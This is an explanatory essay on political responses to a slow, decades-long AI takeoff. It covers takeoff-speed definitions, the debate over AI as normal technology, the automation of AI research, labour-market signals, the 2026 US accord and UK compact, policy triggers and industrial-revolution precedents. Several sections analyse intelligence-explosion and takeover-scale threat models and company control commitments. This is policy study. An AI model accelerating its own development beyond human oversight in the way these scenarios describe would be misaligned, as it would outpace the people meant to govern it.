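# Political Adaptation to a Decades-Long AI Takeoff: Minimum Income, Resource Sharing and Research Bans

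## What a decades-long takeoff would be

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The starting point is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks. Estimates of how long the transition would take range from minutes to centuries. A slow takeoff, in the sense that matters most for politics, would last decades, and several governments would come and go before it ended.

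Writers on AI policy most often discuss three responses. A guaranteed minimum income would keep everyone's income above a set floor, whether or not they work. Benefit sharing would give people or countries outside AI development a claim on its gains. A ban would permanently stop some kinds of AI research, while a moratorium would stop them for a set time or until stated conditions are met. All of these need legislation, and some need agreement between rival states, so their prospects depend heavily on how much time there is.

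### Definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his terms a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the equation behind the classes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

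Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Bostrom expected effort to grow, first because a human-level machine would attract money and researchers, and later because the machine would do much of the work itself. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own actions become the main source of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, since a machine could quickly read much of what humanity has written and its owners could buy more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one.

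The equation also shows what a slow takeoff would need. Suppose that after the crossover, effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and the takeoff lasts decades only if the growth rate is low. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises faster, each step takes longer than the one before. So a takeoff of decades requires either a weak feedback loop or problems that get harder about as fast as the machines get better at solving them. Commentary in the reading-group guide expresses doubt that Bostrom ruled this out. Developers would probably have used up the easy gains from extra hardware and unread text on the way to human level, and could not repeat them.

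Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined the speed of takeoff by the time between near human-level AI and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They also suggested a different endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. They called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months, and slow if it took years or decades. They thought a slow takeoff more desirable, mainly because more people would have time to work on the dangers. Bostrom would classify a five-year takeoff, which they call slow, as moderate.

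Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, uses "slow takeoff" for something much faster than a decades-long transition. By his definition, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic boom, soon followed by a faster one. Tom Davidson, who built a model of this kind of takeoff, considers "slow" a misnomer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with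 significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

Some writers prefer the term "soft takeoff", which is as much about how widely the change spreads as how long it takes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) uses it for a transition in which many parts of society change together in small steps, instead of one project racing ahead. The essay suggests that it may be more useful in practice to ask whether a few developers will control the outcome or society as a whole will shape it than to ask how long the transition will take.

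### Three clocks

People who disagree about takeoff speed are often measuring different things. They may mean how quickly the best AI systems become more capable, how quickly those capabilities spread into actual use (diffusion), or how quickly institutions such as laws, agencies, professions and schools change.

Effective compute, an input to AI capability, has grown fairly regularly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calculates its growth by multiplying three yearly factors. Computation per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together they make effective compute grow roughly tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade if the trends hold. How this converts into ability is far less certain. If each further step in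 ability needs a multiple of the compute that the last one needed, progress will be slow even with this growth in compute. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially. The study leaves open both explosive change over months and slow shifts over decades.

Diffusion can lag so far behind capability that economic figures become misleading. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online essay, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and points out that the AI part may have no major effect on the total until it is close to transforming it. In a made-up example, the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent. Total growth is about 4 per cent after five years and about 30 per cent after ten. Anyone watching only the output figures would see little sign of the AI part's steady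 growth in the first half of the decade.

Institutions change when enough people agree to change them, so they have no natural pace. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become apparent. They consider changes in users' habits slow but predictable, and institutional reform much more uncertain.

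Bostrom's classes describe only the speed of capability growth. For political adaptation, it matters more how that speed compares with the speed of legislation and adoption. If capability took forty years to develop and legislation took five years to pass, governments could correct their mistakes several times. If capability took four years, a law could arrive after the situation it addressed had passed, even if hospitals and factories were adopting the technology slowly.

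### The "normal technology" argument and the reply to it

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that AI's impact will take decades even if its methods improve quickly. Their examples of "normal" technology include electricity, and they expect AI to bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long causal chain separates a laboratory result from deployment.

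Narayanan described four stages of AI development and adoption in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, and early users find out what the products are good for. People then restructure organisations, professions and laws around the technology, which takes decades. He thinks this last stage has not really begun, even in software engineering, where coding agents caught on early.

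His historical model is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, with belts and gears that carried its power across the building. When electricity arrived, owners tried to replace only the engine, which did not work. The gains came once they saw that electricity could power each machine wherever it stood, which let them lay out the whole floor around the assembly line. The transition took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training, hiring and firing workers.

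Narayanan thinks similar factors slow AI. His team measured models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks is valuable to a business if they are always the same 70 per cent, and close to useless if it may fail at any of them without warning. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software work even before AI. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the product. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly an AI system designs it.

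He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He doubts that even this would bring sudden change, because most of the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. The argument is stronger on jobs than on dangers because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their separate argument about misuse depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from a given capability and how well society can build resilience.

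The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the strongest reply in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan in the magazine Asterisk. She described a world in which companies apply AI almost exclusively to building better AI. Outsiders would see little for a few years, then suddenly encounter systems that nothing on the market had prepared them for. She argued that Narayanan's evidence is about how long it takes to automate the last job, which depends on the most conservative adopters in fields like medicine and law. She was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, and harmful uses do not require regulators' approval or adoption by reluctant customers.

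Narayanan answered that slow takeoff is core to his thinking, by which he means that effects on the rest of the world will be gradual no matter what happens inside AI companies. Cotra asked him to imagine seeing clearly into the companies and finding that people were rapidly coming to defer to AI systems across broad areas, letting them work at the level of a team leader, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. He agreed that this would be really strong evidence and said it would substantially change his views.

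Some evidence of that kind has since appeared. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, between March and August 2026. Writing code falls far short of running a budget, but the second figure is close to what Cotra had in mind.

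Chan and colleagues also examine how such automation could compress years of progress into months. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. But new ideas also get harder to find. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades over time if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The best estimates Chan and colleagues found, for three subfields of AI, put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The data behind these estimates are thin, and it is a large assumption that nothing else would slow progress.

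Narayanan's remaining defence is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and that research also needs creativity and judgement, which a computer cannot check. This looks weaker than it did in July. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the recent products of AI systems. Narayanan can still reply that mathematics is the most checkable subject. Cotra's argument leaves his case about the reorganisation of hospitals, law firms and factories largely intact, but makes it less reassuring, because capability could go from human level to far beyond it before most organisations had finished adapting to the first chatbots.

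### What could stretch a takeoff over decades

AI capability itself would take decades to develop only if something held it back for a long time, and physical inputs are the obvious candidates. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, and that a single large training run can take three months or more. The supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, although developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Energy could also be a limit, since the largest data centres need gigawatts of power. However, Genewein and colleagues take current investment in energy and data centres as a sign that growth could continue until at least the end of this decade.

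Their growth factors show roughly how severe the limits would have to be. At tenfold a year, effective compute takes ten years to grow ten-billion-fold. If spending on hardware stopped growing, cheaper chips and better algorithms would still give 4.5-fold a year, and the same growth would take about 15 years. If algorithms stopped improving as well, it would take about 57 years. Nobody knows how much effective compute separates AGI from superintelligence, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a shortage of money or electricity would not be enough to make the takeoff last decades, and that algorithmic progress would have to stall too. Both could happen together, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. The limited data that Chan and colleagues found suggest that software advances alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion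 if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

Slow adoption could hold back AI's capabilities as well as its impact. Narayanan argues that an agent that books travel or runs errands has to learn from its failures, and that much of this learning must happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. This limits how fast AI can improve, because people are reluctant to serve as test subjects and mistakes cost money. Narayanan accepts that it would count heavily against this limit if training on games, code and simulations turned out to prepare AI for messy real-world work.

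Cost also slows automation. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a study of computer vision that predicts automation in two phases. Firms first automate the tasks where it is already profitable. The roll-out then slows because the remaining tasks require new business models or much cheaper AI. The wait for cheaper AI may be short. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history.

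Governments could also slow AI on purpose. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the preferred plan is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* dismisses the scenario, mainly for its economics.

### How far events up to December 2026 fit

A decades-long takeoff is a scenario to analyse, but it should not be the default forecast. Recent progress in AI capabilities fits it badly. In 2023 the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. By the time Chan and colleagues wrote, AI systems could complete tasks that take an expert hours to days, and a tentative extrapolation suggested they would complete months-long projects by mid-2028. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that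 these abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and judge that the productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion. This is evidence against an explosion already being under way, but much weaker evidence for a takeoff lasting decades, because progress can be steady and still very fast, as when effective compute grows tenfold every year.

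Chan and colleagues also think that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that no one knows at what point frictions will slow it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close that point is, because the companies hold much of the relevant data internally.

Christiano, the person most closely associated with the phrase "slow takeoff", does not use it to mean a takeoff lasting decades. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt change than Christiano does. One researcher's forecast is only limited evidence of how fast a takeoff would be.

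Adoption looks more like what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In his July keynote, Narayanan described a huge gap between what people in various occupations could use AI for and what they do use it for, and said that reliability is the concern they cite most. Use is still growing quickly, and Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Replacing whole jobs is harder. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation. The models could not yet do so. Even daily use is weak evidence of Narayanan's final stage, since people can use AI every day in a firm that has not reorganised anything around it.

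## How a warning becomes a law

The main political advantage of a decades-long takeoff is time. Bostrom thought such a takeoff unlikely, but he wrote that it would let governments try one approach after another. New kinds of expert could train and earn credentials. Groups that were losing out could organise campaigns, and countries that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. He expected that governments would have to rely on existing institutions in a takeoff of months or years. He also thought that a slow takeoff would make most earlier preparations obsolete, because better solutions would gradually emerge. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the opposite case, in which rapid change leaves no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

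Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to estimate what the extra time would be worth. Safety researchers do not yet know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff they would know much more about the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change or beyond, and the total amount of safety work might become hundreds of times larger. From these two guesses, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should try to bring about a slow takeoff but aim today's safety research at a fast one, because extra work matters more where there will be less of it.

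In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AI and future suffering, Brian Tomasik expected that "society will pick up the slack" as the topic became more prominent. He wrote most of that passage in May 2014. In February 2015 he added that a wave of publicity had followed Bostrom's book, far sooner than he had imagined. He was right that the topic would get more attention. But the publicity is no evidence against another possibility he raised, that AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries cannot stop because they are racing each other.

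### The argument from visible signals

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser set out the optimistic case as a chain of steps. He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he took the structure of the argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. He wanted to know whether "elites", roughly the people who run governments and large companies, would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by anyone else. The argument goes like this:

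1. Visible signals will probably precede human-level AI.
2. If leaders see the signals, they will probably take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, they will handle the arrival of AI well.

Muehlhauser offered some support for each step. Progress in vision, speech and games had been mostly smooth, and new ideas in AI often need years of small adjustments. Leaders had acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and were spending heavily on climate change. An AI disaster would also hurt the leaders themselves, so even selfish ones have a reason to prevent it. Once they decided to act, they could find good advice by following simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates, and use early AI systems to work on safety problems.

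He did not endorse the argument and objected to each step. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10 per cent. He pointed out that leaders often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he thought their safety measures would probably be insufficient. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions he published later, his own answer to the question was "probably not".

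Each step can be fairly likely and the conclusion still unlikely. Muehlhauser's first objection caps the probability of visible signals at about 0.9. Suppose that leaders who see the signals take serious measures with probability 0.7, and that serious measures are enough with probability 0.5. Then:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The last two numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where improvement would help most. Making the signals certain would raise the result only to 0.35, while raising the chance that measures are enough from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise it to 0.44. If there is also a one-in-five chance that AI turns out well without any measures, the overall probability of a good outcome rises from 0.32 to about 0.39.

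Historical cases could in principle provide better numbers. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick examined how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI in some way. MIRI published the findings after only a few cases had been examined, and the resemblance was weak. The risk from geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, was far too small to be comparable, and the eradication of smallpox was only somewhat similar.

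### Signals that people read differently

Muehlhauser worried that signals might not appear. Even when they do, people may disagree about what they mean, as with the 2026 evidence on young workers' jobs.

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to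 AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

All of these findings could be correct. Employers may be keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do, which would fit the American and French figures. Or something else may have made employers cautious, with beginners among the first to suffer, which fits the Canadian figures better. The timing does not show which of these is right, because central banks were raising interest rates when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

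The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If AI is eliminating entry-level jobs in many careers, governments may need a permanent new way for people to gain experience. If employers are reacting to an ordinary slowdown, hiring will recover and much of the money spent on adjusting to AI will be wasted. Four years after the French decline began, a cautious finance minister could still reasonably ask for more data.

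Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. A government that acts too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A slow takeoff eases the dilemma by giving governments more time to collect evidence and undo mistakes, but it also makes waiting easier to justify.

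Clearer signals may come late. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects AI to become far more prominent in politics once human-level systems are in wide use. Systems can take years to come into wide use, so the best ones may already be well past human level when voters become alarmed. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the possibility of mass unemployment well before superhuman AI, and notes that mass unemployment has often led to unrest. A signal like that would be hard to overlook, but governments would then be designing their response during a crisis.

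### From attention to action in 2026

Public worry has slowed technologies before. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* lists human gene editing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe among its examples. But leaders who take a warning seriously may speed up development instead.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which RAND, an American research organisation, ran one scenario six times with participants advising the president of the United States. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reported that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to accelerate American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing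 to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. The more aggressive responses would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Exercises are weak evidence of what real officials would do, but these show that leaders can see the signals and still fail to take safety measures.

The American government's real response in the autumn of 2026 was quick but hard to interpret. On 14 September, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Fifteen days later, he hosted the major American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI of every kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House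 Accord*, 2026). In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

The two November statements are compatible because the accord contains guardrails that companies accept by choice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force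 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

A statement binds nobody, and the speaker can reverse it the next day. A voluntary commitment with a date gives outsiders something to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But a company that has not done so risks only its reputation and the government's goodwill, whereas under a binding law a regulator or court could penalise it. By December the United States had moved from statements to dated voluntary commitments in under three months. It could move that fast because the accord needed no vote in Congress, but for the same reason a later president or a reluctant company could easily abandon it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety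 Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but the executive order left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026).

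Britain has chosen a slower route. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

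The G20 cannot make law, so even a successful compact would be a set of political promises. Parliament would still have to pass a bill, and a regulator would have to apply it. Negotiating internationally first makes sense because companies can move and a purely British rule might achieve little, but it means the domestic process has to wait. Bills to ban superintelligence would skip the voluntary stage, if a legislature passed one.

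### Whether the measures would be enough

The last step of the Shulman–Muehlhauser argument is the weakest. The cryptographer Wei Dai, whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, thought that steady progress in both AI and AI safety could still end badly, with leaders scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down and fund research on controlling it, probably too late to make a difference. The economist James Miller worried about rivalry between states. Two countries may both prefer that both go slowly, yet each may gain by speeding up, whatever the other does. Robin Hanson, also an economist, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

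Paul Christiano was more hopeful at the time. He expected that it would become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that human-level AI was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as a result. He also expected each new problem in controlling AI to be only slightly harder than one developers had already faced, with only slightly worse consequences if they failed. Developers would have a commercial reason to solve each one, because badly controlled systems are less useful.

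A decades-long takeoff favours Christiano's view, because it leaves more room for small steps and for recovering from failures. It does less to reduce rivalry, since two countries that distrust each other can race for 30 years as well as for three, although they also have longer to negotiate. Even on Christiano's hopeful view, people have to learn from each failure before a more serious one happens, and how often they can do that depends on how quickly institutions react.

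### Response lag

Response lag is the time between a problem's becoming visible and a measure against it taking effect. Statisticians have to establish that the problem exists. Politicians have to agree that it deserves a law, and a legislature has to pass one. Officials then have to write detailed rules, hire staff and start enforcing them. Suppose these stages take two years, one year, two years and three years, which makes eight in all. The figure is illustrative, and earlier technological changes sometimes took far longer to absorb. The number of full rounds of correction is then

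length of takeoff ÷ response lag, rounded down.

In a 30-year takeoff, a government with an eight-year lag could complete three rounds, and it could see how its first law failed before writing the second. In a three-year takeoff, it could not complete even one. Politicians would only just have agreed by the end that the problem deserved a law, and that law would take effect five years after the takeoff ended. A government that cut its lag to one year could complete three rounds in the same three years.

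More attempts make success more likely. If one attempt works with probability 0.32, as in the example above, then at least one of three independent attempts works with probability about 0.7. This is the simplest trial-and-error argument for a slow takeoff, but it is too optimistic. The attempts would not be independent, because the same lobbies and foreign rivals would be there each time. An early failure might also do damage that no later law could repair.

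Laws would also tend to be out of date by the time they took effect. If effective compute grew ten-billion-fold over a 30-year takeoff, it would grow about 460-fold during each eight-year lag. If a legislature wrote detailed rules for the systems that existed at the time, officials would end up enforcing those rules on very different systems.

### Policy triggers

A policy trigger is a measurable event, defined in advance, that automatically brings a measure into force. The legislature debates the measure and funds the preparations before anyone needs it, so most of the delay comes before the problem appears. Xavier recommends such "if-then" rules where uncertainty is high. Under these rules, certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. He also recommends that institutions review their arrangements on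 a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months.

The right kind of trigger depends on the danger. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for workers can respond to observed effects such as job losses and falling wages. But governments must prepare that support early, because extra unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years to legislate and set up.

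A trigger for young workers might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs, which the national statistics office calculates every quarter | Early effects may show up first among beginners |
| Threshold | A gap of at least 15 per cent for four quarters in a row | One bad quarter should not start the scheme |
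| Measure | Unemployment benefit lasts twice as long for workers leaving those jobs, and they receive a training grant from a fund that already holds the money | Payments can start without a new vote |
| Expiry | The scheme ends when the gap stays below 10 per cent for four quarters, or after three years unless the legislature renews it | The lower figure stops the scheme from switching on and off around 15 per cent |

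If the office needed three months to publish its figures and the benefits agency another three to start paying, help would arrive about 18 months after the gap first reached 15 per cent. That is soon enough to matter even in a three-year takeoff. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining might not be enough if job losses were sudden and very broad, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

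People may dispute the indicator. The gap that the Stanford economists found would pass the 15 per cent threshold if it lasted four quarters, but an opponent could cite the Canadian finding and say that AI was not the cause. Another possible signal comes from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest reassessing plans that assume a slow transition once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Whether AI has reached that point depends heavily on how automation is defined. According to Anthropic's figures for 2026, AI systems write well over half of the company's approved code but complete well under half of its research and development work with only high-level supervision.

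Even a good indicator is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed indicators of how well a country could withstand and adapt to risks from AI, and tried them on Australia. They had no agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries, so they could not easily tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Up-to-date information was also often hard to find.

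People can also game a trigger. Employers could change job titles or hire through contractors, and a government short of money could revise the list of exposed jobs. The problem is worse for triggers based on AI capabilities, because the companies that would face the restrictions hold much of the data. Sarma and colleagues note that individual companies may be reluctant to develop or share measures of how far AI has automated their research, partly because they fear regulation. An independent statistics office and several separate indicators would make gaming harder, but would also give people more to argue about.

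For reasons like these, Sarma and colleagues advise against letting capability indicators trigger policies automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The history they describe partly supports automatic triggers, however, since governments that had made no advance commitments did little. A reasonable compromise is to make a measure automatic where a false alarm would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with longer benefits. For a drastic measure, such as halting a company's research, the trigger could instead require a public review and a vote by a fixed date.

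Repeal is the most basic weakness, because in most countries a legislature can cancel what an earlier one promised. The temptation to repeal is greatest just after a trigger fires, when the costs begin and the people paying them have a reason to lobby. Bostrom similarly thought that income guarantees won through mass protest would be short-lived unless support for them became part of permanent power structures. Money already set aside in a separate fund would help prevent repeal, as would a large group of voters already receiving payments. But voters can protect such a scheme only while they have enough influence to punish a government that cancels it, and a long takeoff could weaken that influence.

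## How societies adapted to earlier technological change

Governments have often taken much longer to respond than the eight years assumed above. Britain, the first country to industrialise, took 31 years to get from its first law on factory children to one with salaried inspectors, and it never effectively helped the hand weavers whose trade collapsed. Some later transitions went better, but in most of them people adapted by finding other work, and governments responded afterwards or not at all.

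### Output and wages in industrial Britain

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, after decades in which the economy had grown but wages had barely risen. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared estimates of national output with an index of real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent, with no growth in real wages from 1800 to 1830. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

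Allen estimates that the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while the profit share rose from 20 per cent to over 40. He explains this with a growth model in which property owners do the saving. New machines made capital more valuable, so its yearly return rose from about 10 per cent to over 20, and the owners reinvested much of what they earned. By mid-century there was enough capital to make full use of the new methods, and wages began to rise with productivity. If he is right, the pause in wage growth ended because of this investment, and political reform had little to do with it.

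Other historians dispute the figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects the rise in output per worker to 39 per cent and cites two other estimates of the rise in real wages over the same 60 years, 35 per cent and 46.5 per cent. The lower estimate implies hardly a pause, and the higher implies none. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these estimates to Allen's, and his own objection is about prices.

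He argues that measuring the labour share requires adjusting wages for the price of what the country produces. Allen had to use the price of what workers buy, because nobody had yet compiled a suitable series of output prices. Suppose a mill worker makes 100 yards of cloth that sell for a shilling each, and receives 60 shillings. Better machines then raise output to 150 yards, and competition cuts the price to eightpence. The cloth still sells for 100 shillings in total and the worker still receives 60, so the labour share has not changed. But if bread costs as much as before, the worker can buy no more of it. The gain has gone to the people who buy the cloth, many of them abroad.

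With this correction, Crafts finds that the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 per cent. Profits took a larger share, mostly at the expense of landowners. Crafts also stresses that there was little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, while the population grew at a rate that would have cut wages sharply in earlier centuries.

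Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, uses the more optimistic findings in this dispute to argue against people who want to slow AI down. He is right that what happened to average wages is contested. But average wages can hold steady while a whole trade is ruined, and nobody seriously disputes that the handloom weavers' trade was.

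### The handloom weavers

Machines transformed spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. People still wove the yarn into cloth by hand, at home, so cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. Economists who saw this concluded that new machinery would always be this painless. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers.

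By then the weavers' pay had collapsed. Their average weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821 and added a chapter on the harm it could do.

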